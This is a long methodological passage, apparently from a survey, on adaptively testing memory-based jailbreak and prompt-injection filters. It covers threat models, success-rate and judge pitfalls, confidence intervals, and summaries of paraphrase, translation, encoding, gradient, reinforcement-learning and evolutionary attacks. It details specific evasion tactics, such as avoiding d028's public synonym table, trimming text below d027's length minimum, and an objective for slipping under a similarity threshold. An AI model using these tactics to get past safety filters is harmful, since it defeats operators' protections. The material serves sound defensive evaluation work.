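Another check from image testing fails on text for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks that use gradients to beat those that don't, and treat the opposite result as a sign of a faulty attack. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on text, so the opposite result wouldn't be surprising there. Testers can still use a similar check, since an attacker with more information about the filter should do at least as well as one with less.

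### What the attacker of a memory-based filter knows and can do

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: seeing its internal workings, seeing its output with numerical scores, and seeing only its output. A memory-based filter has several parts, and an attacker can have different access to each. An attacker might have a copy of the encoder, for instance, but see only text from the protected model.

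| Choice | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker | What the stronger attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Doesn't know which it is | Has a copy | Can measure offline how far a rewrite has moved from the original |
| Threshold | Doesn't know it | Knows it | Knows how far from a record is far enough |
| Stored items | Doesn't know them | Has a copy | With the encoder and threshold, can compute every verdict offline |
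| Feedback | Gets the same reply for a block and a refusal | Sees blocks, or even similarity scores | Can tell which changes help |
| Accounts | Has one | Has many | Can continue after a ban |
| Write access | Has none | Can add or relabel records | Can corrupt the memory itself |

The evaluator should specify carefully what feedback the attacker gets, because scores reveal more than blocks do. Suppose the blocking threshold is 0.85 and three successive rewrites score 0.97, 0.93 and 0.88. An attacker who sees only the blocks learns that all three failed, while one who sees the scores also learns that the changes are working and that one more may be enough. The evaluator should also assume that attackers can tell a filter's block from a model's refusal unless the operator has made the two indistinguishable, including in response time.

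If the filter stores the prompts it blocks, anyone who can send prompts can influence what it stores without breaking in. This counts as write access and makes poisoning possible.

A sensible default attacker knows the encoder and the threshold, sees which prompts are blocked but not their scores, and has many accounts. Many filters use public encoders, and attackers can buy or create accounts. It is harder to decide whether to assume the attacker also knows the stored items.

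### What a secret store is worth

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Unlike an encryption key, an attack store meets neither condition very well.

If the filter's records of past attacks leak, the operator can't generate a new set to replace them, the way they could instantly replace a leaked key. Removing the leaked records would also unblock the attacks they cover.

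Attackers can learn some of what the store contains by sending prompts. If the filter blocks a well-known jailbreak, the store must contain an entry similar enough to meet the threshold. Much of the store may also come from public jailbreak collections, which an attacker can download to build a substitute store for practice. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar test for image defenses, in which the attacker develops adversarial images on a similar classifier and then tries them on the real one.

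Secrecy does make the attacker use more live prompts. In the earlier invented example, an attacker with a copy of the filter needed three or four live tries. One without needed about 67, or about 22 if the attacker could tell when a rewrite had passed the filter and build on it. The extra tries take time and give the operator more chances to notice the attack. But this advantage shrinks as the attacker collects verdicts, and it disappears if the store leaks.

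An evaluator can measure how much a filter depends on secrecy by running the attacks twice, once with the store hidden from the attacker and once with it known. If the attack success rate (ASR) is 20% when the store is hidden and 60% when it is known, the operator has to guard the store as carefully as a password, but can't change it like a password if it leaks.

### Counting successes by goal

For n goals and at most K tries per goal, the attack success rate (ASR) is

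ASR(K) = (number of goals for which at least one of the first K tries succeeds) ÷ n

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. Researchers also use the name for other quantities. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all tries from the share of goals achieved in at least one try. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if every try succeeds. If an attack works half the time on every goal and gets ten independent tries, the average is 50%, the any-try rate is 99.9% and the every-try rate is 0.1%. The every-try rate shows how dependable an attack is, but the any-try rate is the relevant one for a filter's security because a single harmful answer means the filter has failed.

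The count should also include every goal that any of the attack methods achieves. If one method succeeds on 30 of 100 goals and another succeeds on 30 different ones, each has a 30% success rate, but an attacker who tries both achieves 60% of the goals. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way for images.

An ASR means little without K, the number of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation had drawn 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG had drawn only one. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success.

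Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number and arrangement of tries. On the small open model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 answers per goal. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, succeeded on 32% with one answer. When both could use up to five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The rewriting method also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

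A test should report ASR at several values of K and include a baseline in which the attacker sends the plain request K times. That baseline can be strong. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests from Llama 2, with the randomness of its output set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached about 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

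Neither experiment involved a filter, but repetition matters for a filter with a fixed store of past attacks. If a plain request passes once, perhaps because the store holds only disguised ones, it will pass every time, and the attacker can keep sending it until the model complies.

Running thousands of tries is expensive, and Feng and colleagues, who modelled repeated sampling with a beta distribution, offer a shortcut. From the ASR after n tries, they estimate the ASR after a larger number N:

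ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the curve to the early results. If the ASR is 60% after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 tries is 80%. In their experiments, estimates made from 100 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple projection. The method assumes that each goal has a fixed chance of success per try. An attacker who learns from blocks improves along the way, so an evaluator who claims a result for 300 tries should run all 300.

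### Checking the judge and the goals

Most evaluators use an automated judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. Of 50 Vicuna answers chosen for review, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they neither refused the request nor helped with it.

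Even judges built to score jailbreaks can give different results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, reports that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the models tested.

The evidence on how well automated judges agree with people seems contradictory. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that models gave under attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and combining them did not solve the problem. In *GuidedBench* (2025), by contrast, three language models agreed with two human experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of 700 answers.

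A likely reason is that the two studies sampled different answers. *GuidedBench* drew its 700 at random from all the answers in the study, which probably included many easy cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. Those answers are harder to judge than average, and they are the ones that raise an ASR. A judge can therefore have high overall agreement and still produce many false successes.

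A judge's false positives matter more when the attacker gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and the errors are independent. If an attacker gets 300 harmless answers for one goal, the chance that the judge wrongly reports at least one success is 95%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the effect with one try per goal:

expected ASR = (share of true successes the judge recognises) × (true ASR) + (share of failures it marks as successes) × (1 − true ASR)

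Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) against a good filter is 2%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also marks 5% of failures as successes. The expected measured ASR is then 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes are false. With the same judge, that share grows as the filter improves.

Checking answers by hand is the most reliable remedy. Nasr and colleagues read all their successful attacks to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. An evaluator should also read some supposed failures, because a judge can miss real successes. When there are too many answers to read, *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests having people check a sample of the judge's reported successes, then multiplying the attack success rate by the share they confirm.

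The judge should not resemble the filter either. Rando and colleagues describe a defense that screens answers with the test's own judge, which would give it a perfect score by definition. This is a risk for MEMBRANE, SafetyMem and similar designs in which a language model makes the final decision. Tests of these designs should use human judges or a different model from the one in the filter.

The goals need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke the policy it was meant to break. Unless testers remove such requests, the ASR will include answers that nobody needed to block.

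### Measuring false refusals

The evaluator has to report the ASR with the false refusal rate (FRR) at the same threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve showing how both kinds of error change with the threshold. For an adaptive test, the evaluator has to rerun the attack at each threshold, because rewrites tuned to pass at 0.80 may succeed much less often at 0.70 than rewrites tuned for 0.70.

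The harmless prompts should include some that resemble attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that trained classifiers for prompt injection had learned to react to single words such as "ignore", and introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words, to measure the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several newer classifiers on NotInject. One, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one typical attack word and 10.62% of those with three.

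These results concern trained classifiers, and a memory-based filter can make different mistakes, so its test set should be based on the attacks in its own store. For each common type of stored attack, the evaluator can collect harmless prompts with the same form, such as role-play for a novel, a question in Zulu or a request to decode Base64 for a programming class. The evaluator should report results for these prompts separately from results for ordinary ones. If the filter blocks 10% of the former and 0.5% of the latter, the combined rate can be anywhere in between, depending on the mix.

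### Confidence intervals

A test on 200 goals gives only an estimate of the ASR on all goals of that kind. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share p out of n is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If no attack succeeds, p is 0 and the interval has no width, which implies certainty that the ASR is exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), also fails in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests.

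They recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If an attack succeeds on none of 50 goals, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its attack success rate (ASR) runs from 0% to 7.1%, so the designer can't rule out a true ASR of 5%. With no successes on 200 goals, the interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

Here n is the number of goals, not the number of tries, so sending 300 prompts for each of 50 goals produces 15,000 results but an n of 50. Even 50 may be too high if many of the goals are variations on one request. The interval accounts only for chance in which goals the evaluator picked. It doesn't account for a weak attack, so a better attacker's success rate may well exceed its upper end.

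### How an F1 score can mislead

Many papers on jailbreak filters report F1. If r is the share of attacks that the filter detects and P is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, then

F1 = 2Pr / (P + r)

If the test contains no harmless prompts, every flagged prompt is an attack. P is then 1, whatever the filter does, and

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

This F1 contains no information beyond r, but is a larger number. The main results for MAAG, the filter that Leng and colleagues tested on sets of 850 attacks, show the pattern:

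| Detector, attack and model | Share detected | 2r/(1 + r) | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool, GCG, Mistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.23 |
| MAAG, Zulu, Llama3-8B | 0.32 | 0.485 | 0.48 |
| MAAG, GCG, Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

All 30 pairs of figures for MAAG fit the formula after allowing for rounding, but a few pairs for rival detectors don't. For example, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text has 0.95 for both figures on Base64 prompts, where the formula gives 0.97. A filter that blocked every prompt would have a perfect F1 of 1 on this test.

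Adding harmless prompts helps, but the score then depends on how many there are. If the test has m harmless prompts for each attack, and f is the share of them that the filter flags, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + m × f)

A filter that detects 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.95 on a test set with no harmless prompts, 0.92 with one per attack, 0.75 with ten and 0.26 with a hundred. Galinkin and Sablotny's vector database had an F1 of 0.793 on a pool with about ten harmless prompts per jailbreak, so the two scores don't show that it is worse than MAAG. MEMBRANE uses the name F1 for a different quantity. Reporting the attack success rate (ASR) and false refusal rate (FRR) separately avoids these problems.

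### A sample test report

The following one-page report applies the rules to an invented filter. All the results are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Filter X in front of Model M; basic blocking rule, 12,000 stored jailbreaks, threshold 0.80 |
| Claim | An attacker who sends at most 300 prompts per goal gets a harmful answer for at most 10% of goals. The system refuses at most 2% of ordinary harmless prompts. |
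| Attacker's knowledge | Design, encoder and threshold, but not the stored jailbreaks |
| Feedback | The reply, including whether the filter blocked the prompt, but no scores |
| Access | Any number of accounts; no write access to the store |
| Goals | 200 harmful requests that Model M refuses when asked once |
| Success | The answer gives specific harmful help that the prompt did not contain |

| Attack | Tries per goal | Goals achieved | ASR | 95% interval |
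|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old jailbreaks, unchanged | 1 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.8–5.0% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 99 | 38 | 19.0% | 14.2–25.0% |
| Automated search | 180 | 47 | 23.5% | 18.2–29.8% |
| People | 20 | 40 | 20.0% | 15.0–26.1% |
| **All four together** | **300** | **74** | **37.0%** | **30.6–43.9%** |
| All four, with the store known | 300 | 118 | 59.0% | 52.1–65.6% |
| All four, with the filter off | 300 | 171 | 85.5% | 80.0–89.7% |
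| Plain request, repeated | 300 | 6 | 3.0% | 1.4–6.4% |

With the attacks in the order shown, the combined attack success rate (ASR) was 2% after one try, 6% after 10, 19.5% after 100, 31% after 280 and 37% after 300. Doubling the automated search from 90 to 180 tries raised its count from 39 goals to 47, so it was still succeeding on new goals after 90 tries.

The system falsely refused 6 of 1,000 ordinary harmless prompts (0.6%, interval 0.3–1.3%) and 41 of 500 harmless prompts that resembled stored jailbreaks (8.2%, interval 6.1–10.9%).

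In the main test, the automated judge reported success on 91 goals. Two people read those answers and confirmed 71. They also read the highest-scoring answer for each of the other 109 goals and found three more successes, for a total of 74. They checked the other rows in the same way.

The claim about attacks is false, since even the lower end of the interval is three times the promised 10%. The claim about ordinary harmless prompts holds. The filter reduced the ASR from 85.5% to 37%, but the ASR was 59% when the attacker knew the store's contents, so a leak would undo nearly half of that reduction.

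## Testing with paraphrases

The easiest adaptive test of a memory-based filter starts with attacks that the filter already blocks. The tester rewords each one with the filter's matching rule in mind, then checks whether the new version passes the filter and still works on the protected model. A language model can do most of the rewording. Among filters that store past attacks, though, only prompt-shield's d028 detector seems to have a published test of this kind, and that test checked only whether the reworded attacks passed the filter.

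### Twenty rewrites against d028

d028 compares a prompt's words with stored attack sequences and gives partial credit for synonyms listed in its table. In a July 2026 revision of the paper on prompt-shield, Munirathinam added a test with an attacker who has read that table, which is public along with the rest of the code. The test began with 20 known attacks that tell a model to override its instructions. For each one, Munirathinam wrote a version with the same intent, replacing every word found in the table with a synonym that the table lacks. A script confirmed that no table words remained. d028 caught 19 of the 20 originals and none of the rewrites.

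d028's scoring rule explains the result because it treats an unlisted synonym as an unrelated word. Once a paraphrase replaces the telling words, only common words such as "your" and "the" can still match. The attacker doesn't have to search for a gap, because the table lists exactly which words to avoid.

Twenty attacks are enough to show a drop this large. The 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 76% to 99% for the originals and from 0% to 16% for the rewrites. Munirathinam acknowledges that the test covered only override attacks, used a single round of word substitution and examined d028 on its own.

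A more serious limit is that Munirathinam did not run the rewrites on a model. The script checked only their vocabulary, so the claim that the rewrites kept their original intent rests on the author's judgement. The paper describes the 95-point change as a change in attack success rate (ASR), but the test measured only detection, and some of the 20 rewrites might not have diverted a model.

### What the other detectors caught

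prompt-shield runs many detectors together, so a prompt that gets past d028 may still trigger another. Munirathinam's evidence for this comes from an attack on a different detector, d027, which looks for changes in writing style. An instruction hidden in a document usually has a different author from the rest of the text. d027 compares overlapping stretches of 50 tokens on nine measures, such as average word length and the share of capital letters. It ignores any text shorter than 100 tokens, because the measures are unreliable on short passages.

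An attacker can exploit that minimum length. Munirathinam took 20 override attacks, each surrounded by about 250 tokens of harmless text, and deleted the harmless text. d027 caught all 20 long versions and none of the short ones. The full set of 34 detectors still blocked all 20 short versions. One detector, a trained classifier called d022, flagged every attack. With d022 switched off, the other detectors still blocked 14 of the 20, and d028 flagged eight of those.

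This is only modest evidence for combining detectors, because the attack targeted d027 alone and the short versions kept the vocabulary that d028 and the regular expressions look for. Munirathinam does not report running the 20 synonym rewrites through the full set, which would have tested more directly whether other detectors catch what d028 misses. Someone attacking the whole system would need prompts that avoid d028's vocabulary and also get past the trained classifier. Munirathinam leaves that test to a later revision.

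The same revision includes a held-out test, on material not used to design the detectors. The test set was 50 business documents generated from templates, 30 of which contained a hidden instruction written in the same tone as the surrounding text. Munirathinam did not tune the instructions to the detectors' settings, so the test measures how well the detectors handle unfamiliar wording, not how well they withstand an adaptive attack. d027 caught none of the 30, so its F1 score was 0.000.

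Munirathinam contrasts this with an F1 of 1.000 on an earlier synthetic set, where the hidden instructions used conspicuous capital letters. The two scores are not quite comparable, because only the zero is for d027 alone. Munirathinam attributes the perfect score to d027 in isolation, but the paper's results table lists that score for d027 combined with the older regular expressions, which had caught 24 of the 30 attacks without it.

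On the held-out documents, the combined detectors without d022 caught 22 of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, for an F1 of 0.815. Since d027 caught none of the attacks, the regular expressions and d028 must have caught all 22. Both false alarms seem to have come from d027. The combination caught all 18 instructions to leak data, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six overrides and one of six requests for the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model). Overrides and system prompt requests are the attacks that read most like something a legitimate operator might write.

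### Passing the filter and succeeding

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, carried out both checks, though on two trained classifiers with no attack store, ProtectAI-v2 and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas began with 91 prompt injections, 13 from each of seven categories. Some told the model to answer in emoji or code, and others told it to insert a scam. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each injection that kept the instruction but made it read like ordinary document text. For each detector, Biswas kept the lowest-scoring paraphrase of each injection and gave it to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to see whether the model obeyed.

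| | Prompt-Guard-2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals that passed the detector | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewrites that passed the detector | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Originals that worked on the model | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Rewrites that worked on the model | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Rewrites that passed and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |
| *95% interval for the row above* | 8.8–23.1% | 8.8–24.2% |

Although 98.9% of the rewrites got past Prompt-Guard-2, only about one in six both got past it and worked as an attack, so counting only passes would overstate the attacks' success. The detectors also tended to score missed attacks close to zero, meaning almost certainly harmless. An operator who sent only borderline prompts to a human reviewer would therefore miss most of these attacks.

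The rewritten instructions were less effective because wording that looks like ordinary text to a detector can also make the model less likely to follow the instruction. The loss varied by category. The emoji instructions always worked in their original form. After rewriting, 9 of the 13 both passed ProtectAI-v2 and worked, but only 4 of the 13 both passed Prompt-Guard-2 and worked. Three categories that had rarely worked before rewriting, including instructions to answer in reversed text, produced no successes against either detector.

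The one-in-six figure does not show how much rewriting helped the attacker. Biswas also ran 210 unmodified injections from the same seven categories on the same model. Of these, 23% passed Prompt-Guard-2 and worked, and 29% passed ProtectAI-v2 and worked. Both rates are higher than those after rewriting. The sets differ in size and the intervals overlap, but the comparison gives no sign that rewriting every attack helped.

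A sensible attacker would rewrite only the blocked injections. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of working but blocked injections that the attacker could rewrite to pass the filter without breaking them, which Biswas does not report. The selection method also handicapped the attacker, because it kept the paraphrase with the lowest score even when another might have passed and worked better. Biswas treats the reported figures as a lower bound, since a stronger rewriter or more paraphrases would probably raise them.

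### Other measurements of what rewriting costs

Rewriting the injections raised the attack success rate only from 5.94% to 7.5% against *SIEVE* (2025), a defense that protects AI agents from prompt injection. The attacker, a language model called Kimi K2.6, received the defense's scoring policy, its threshold and a record of how it had judged the original injection. The attacker then rewrote each injection once, keeping the same harmful action. It had full information but only one attempt, so this is weak evidence that the defense would resist an attacker who keeps trying and learns from failure.

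*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to three rounds of rewriting, but against a stand-in for the real defense, a language model that received the document containing the injection and flagged manipulative text. Rewriting cut the model's detection rate from 98.9% to 74.3% for injections that gave the agent an order, and from 66.3% to 31.9% for those that stated a false fact.

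The researchers then tried the rewrites on agents protected by the real defense, which removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. Averaged over four models, the attack success rate rose slightly for orders, from 1.7% to 2.4%, and fell for false facts, from 12.2% to 9.8%. The rewrites may have gotten past the stand-in but not the real defense, or they may have become less persuasive to the agent. A tester who tunes paraphrases on a substitute encoder or attack store runs the same two risks, and so has to repeat the final check on the real system.

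### Whether embeddings catch paraphrases

Embeddings might avoid the problem that made d028 fail, because they don't depend on a list of synonyms. Jaiswal and colleagues claim that embedding matching catches paraphrases, even across languages, but concede that attackers can adapt to it. Their experiments can't settle the matter, because they used a fixed set of prompts and did not compare stored attacks with paraphrases of them.

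No published study appears to have tested a store of attack embeddings against paraphrases written to evade it. A few studies are related. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* shows similarity scores for some sample prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests whether embeddings help detect reworded attacks, but it passes the embeddings to a trained classifier instead of comparing them with a store.

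Research on search engines suggests that embeddings cope well with ordinary paraphrase. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an attacker plants a document designed to come up when someone searches for a particular query. When the researchers reworded the query as a possible defense, the planted document still appeared among the top five results more than 90% of the time on eight public data sets. Matching is easier in search than in a filter with a threshold, because the planted document only has to be closer to the query than nearly all the other documents.

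Paraphrases tuned to a detector can evade it far more often than ordinary ones. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) measured the difference on a detector of machine-written text. Plain paraphrasing evaded the detector 3.0% of the time, while a paraphraser trained on the detector's feedback evaded it 72.5% of the time and stayed about as close to the original meaning. A paraphraser trained only to evade reached 89.5%, but its output drifted further from the original meaning.

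A similar gap appears in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), which tries to detect copied system prompts by comparing the answers they produce. It measures performance by the chance that a real copy scores higher than an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance stayed at 0.889 or above even after a complete rewrite of the copied prompt. Adding an instruction to write in a formal academic tone cut it from 0.978 to 0.547 on one benchmark but made almost no difference on another.

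Although neither detector is a jailbreak filter, both results suggest that Jaiswal and colleagues' claim and their concession could both be true. Embeddings may catch most casual rewording but miss much of what a well-informed attacker writes. A tester needs both kinds of paraphrase to find out.

### Rewording, translation, encoding and changes of strategy

Rewording, in the narrow sense, changes an attack's words but not its language or its trick. It works best against filters that store words, such as regular expressions and d028. A filter that stores embeddings should tolerate synonyms better, so a tester may have to restructure whole sentences or change the tone to move a prompt's embedding far enough from the stored ones. If a language model makes the final decision, the rewording must mislead it too.

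Translating an attack out of English defeats a list of English word patterns. The effect on an embedding filter depends on how well the encoder handles the new language, and an encoder can handle Zulu much worse than French. The tester should also confirm that the protected model can process the language, since a translation that gets past the filter doesn't help the attacker if the model can't process it either.

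Encoding a prompt in Base64 or a cipher removes both the familiar words and the readable meaning that a text encoder could represent. When MAAG's memory worked alone, it caught no Base64 prompts and hardly any in Zulu. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) tested eight smaller disguises on detectors of private information. Inserting invisible characters hid 99.7% of the items that a rule-based detector had previously caught. A learned detector resisted six of the eight methods almost completely, but missed 28.2% of the items when digits were spelled out as words. Operators can undo many of these disguises by cleaning or decoding the text before matching, so the tester should attack the filter with that step in place.

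In a change of strategy, the attacker pursues the same goal with a different trick. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues isolated this kind of change in 90 cases. In one, an agent has to settle a buyer's dispute over a damaged item, and the platform's records authorise a refund of $899.99. An attacker could use the buyer's evidence to seek the same harmful result, a refund of $1,074.99, either by ordering the agent to pay it or by falsely stating that it is the authorised amount.

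Without a defense, attacks phrased as orders succeeded 15.0% of the time and those phrased as false statements about the facts 18.6%, averaged over five models. Removing suspicious text cut the rate for orders to 2.4%, but the rate for false statements only to 12.1%. A filter that has stored mostly orders could also be worse at catching false statements.

Changes of strategy matter most when testing filters that store strategies or rules, such as SafetyMem and MEMBRANE, because a reworded attack still uses the same strategy. The MEMBRANE evaluation came closest to testing this by withholding one attack method at a time from the filter's memory, but it did not include new strategies chosen in response to what the memory contained.

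### Running the test

1. *Choose the attacks.* Start with attacks that the filter blocks and that work on the model with the filter off. Otherwise the test will include attacks that had no strength to lose. Use many different requests, and set aside any attacks that already pass the filter.
2. *Decide what to change.* For a word filter, list the stored words and synonyms. For an embedding filter, use a copy of the encoder to measure how far each rewrite has moved from the original. If the store is secret, distance from the original is only a guide, since a rewrite can move away from one record and towards another. For a filter that stores strategies, pick a different trick.
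3. *Write two batches.* Make several ordinary paraphrases of each attack and an equal number that use the information from step 2. The difference between the batches shows how much knowledge of the filter helps the attacker.
4. *Check the request.* *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) has a second model judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original objective. If it doesn't, the judge's reasons go back to the rewriter for another attempt. A person should also read a sample.
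5. *Run both checks on every rewrite.* Send it to the filter, and separately to the model with the filter off. Record the two results together.
6. *Count the goals.* A goal counts as achieved only if the same rewrite both passes and works. Confirm these successes on the complete system.

Suppose a tester starts with 100 blocked attacks and writes five informed paraphrases of each. At least one paraphrase passes the filter for 70 of the attacks, and at least one works on the model for 60. Only 25 attacks have a paraphrase that does both, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. Multiplying 70% by 60% would give 42%, which is wrong because the paraphrases that pass the filter are often not the ones that work on the model. If ordinary paraphrases succeed for 5 of the 100 attacks, knowing the filter has raised the ASR from 5% to 25%.

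The 25% applies only to attacks that the filter originally blocked. If the tester set aside 20 other working attacks because they passed the filter unchanged, the attacker achieves 45 of 120 goals, or 37.5%.

The pass rate is still worth reporting, as long as it is labeled as a pass rate. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) deliberately count only evasion, because what happens after a prompt passes depends on the model behind the detector. Leaving the model out lets them compare missed attacks and false alarms as properties of the detector itself. But their results give little indication of how often an attacker would get harmful help.

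### Mistakes that bias the result

Some mistakes make the test too easy for the filter:

- *Counting the rewriter's refusals.* A safety-trained model may decline to reword a harmful request. Recording that as a failed attack measures the rewriter's safety training, not the filter.
- *Using one request many times.* *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one published attack set shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the string added at the end. Its researchers built a replacement with 850 distinct requests. A filter that recognised the one original request could have scored perfectly on the old set without recognising the attack method.
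- *Letting related prompts into both tuning and testing.* If an operator sets the threshold on three paraphrases of an attack and tests on a fourth, the result will look better than it should. Shire and Kim keep every version of a source prompt in the same part of their data. Harmless prompts need similar care where a filter also stores harmless examples, because a test prompt already in the store will match itself. For that reason, the *Beyond AUROC* researchers removed such duplicates from one of their harmless sets.

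Others make it too hard, so that the filter looks worse than it is:

- *Treating harmless instructions as attacks.* Biswas's early measurements included instructions such as recommending a book, which a detector is arguably right to pass. Biswas removed them and measured again.
- *Testing a fragment out of context.* Biswas also began by scoring injected instructions on their own, although a real injection arrives inside a document. The detectors had no document in which to recognise an intrusion.
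- *Crediting the attack with the model's ordinary behaviour.* A model may use an emoji or switch languages without any injection. Biswas ran the same model on clean documents and subtracted how often this happened.
- *Letting the request become milder.* If a paraphrase turns a request for working instructions into a general question about the subject, it may pass the filter and get a full answer, but the attacker has gained nothing that the filter was supposed to block.

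## Testing with search, optimization and human attackers

A paraphrase test tries only a few rewrites of each attack. A more determined attacker studies how each attempt failed and uses that to write the next one. Programs can repeat this hundreds of times per goal, and people do it by hand.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe these attacks as a loop of four steps:

1. *Propose* one or more candidate prompts.
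2. *Score* each candidate by sending it to the system and measuring how close it came to success.
3. *Select* the most promising ones.
4. *Update* whatever produces the candidates, so that the next batch is better.

Gradient attacks such as GCG use the model's internal numbers to propose changes. GCG estimates which replacement tokens would make a compliant answer more likely, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Standard GCG runs 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations, to tune a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

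In a reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker is a language model that improves with training. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the methods section of the paper describing each defense. In each session, it sent a prompt, received the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 sessions per goal, training adjusted its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

The evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts and doesn't change the attacker model's weights. A language model reads some of these attempts, with their scores and the system's replies, and writes eight new candidates. The search groups attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, so that it doesn't settle on small variations of one idea. A second model grades every attempt from 1 to 10, because marking an attempt only as "failed" would give the search nothing to improve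 on.

| Form | Access it needs | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights of the model, and of the filter's encoder | Hundreds of thousands of evaluations | Filters that compare activations, tested on the evaluator's own machines |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies and a score | Training an attacker model | Many goals against one system |
| Evolutionary search | Replies, and scores if available | Up to a few hundred prompts per goal | A sensible first test of most filters |
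| People | Replies | Time and prize money | Tricks that the programs miss |

### Scoring against both the filter and the model

A search can make progress only if the attacker can tell which failed attempts came closer to passing. If the filter reveals a similarity score, the attacker can compare attempts directly. If it reveals only whether a prompt was blocked, the attacker can send ten small variations of each prompt and count how many pass. A prompt with three passing variations is probably closer to the threshold than one with none. OARS used rejections from image defenses in much the same way.

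For the basic blocking rule, an attacker could look for the prompt x with the highest value of

J(x) = h(x) − λ × max(0, s(x) − t)

Here h(x) is a score from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help the model gives in response to x without the filter. As before, s(x) is the similarity to the nearest stored attack and t is the threshold. The number λ is the weight of the penalty for blocked prompts. The penalty is zero once a prompt passes the filter, so it doesn't push the search further from the stored attacks than necessary.

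Suppose t is 0.80, λ is 5 and the search has four candidates, with invented values:

| Candidate | Similarity s(x) | Harmful help h(x) | J(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Optimizing only for the model's response would select A, which the filter blocks. Optimizing only for passing the filter would select B, which gets almost nothing from the model. The combined objective selects D. It also ranks C above A, although the filter blocks both, because C nearly passes. On a live system the attacker never learns h(x) for a blocked prompt, but an evaluator can measure it by running the filter and the model separately.

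Chang and colleagues report one of the few adaptive tests of a store of past jailbreaks, the one used by GuardrailAgent. They reworded 1,440 prompts, stopping when a prompt's similarity to the stored ones fell below the threshold. Only 232 (16.1%) got past the store, which is somewhat encouraging for the filter. Only 20 (1.4%) worked on the model, compared with 4.9% without rewording, but this is much weaker evidence because the search ignored whether the rewrites still worked on the model.

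### An attack on stored reference directions

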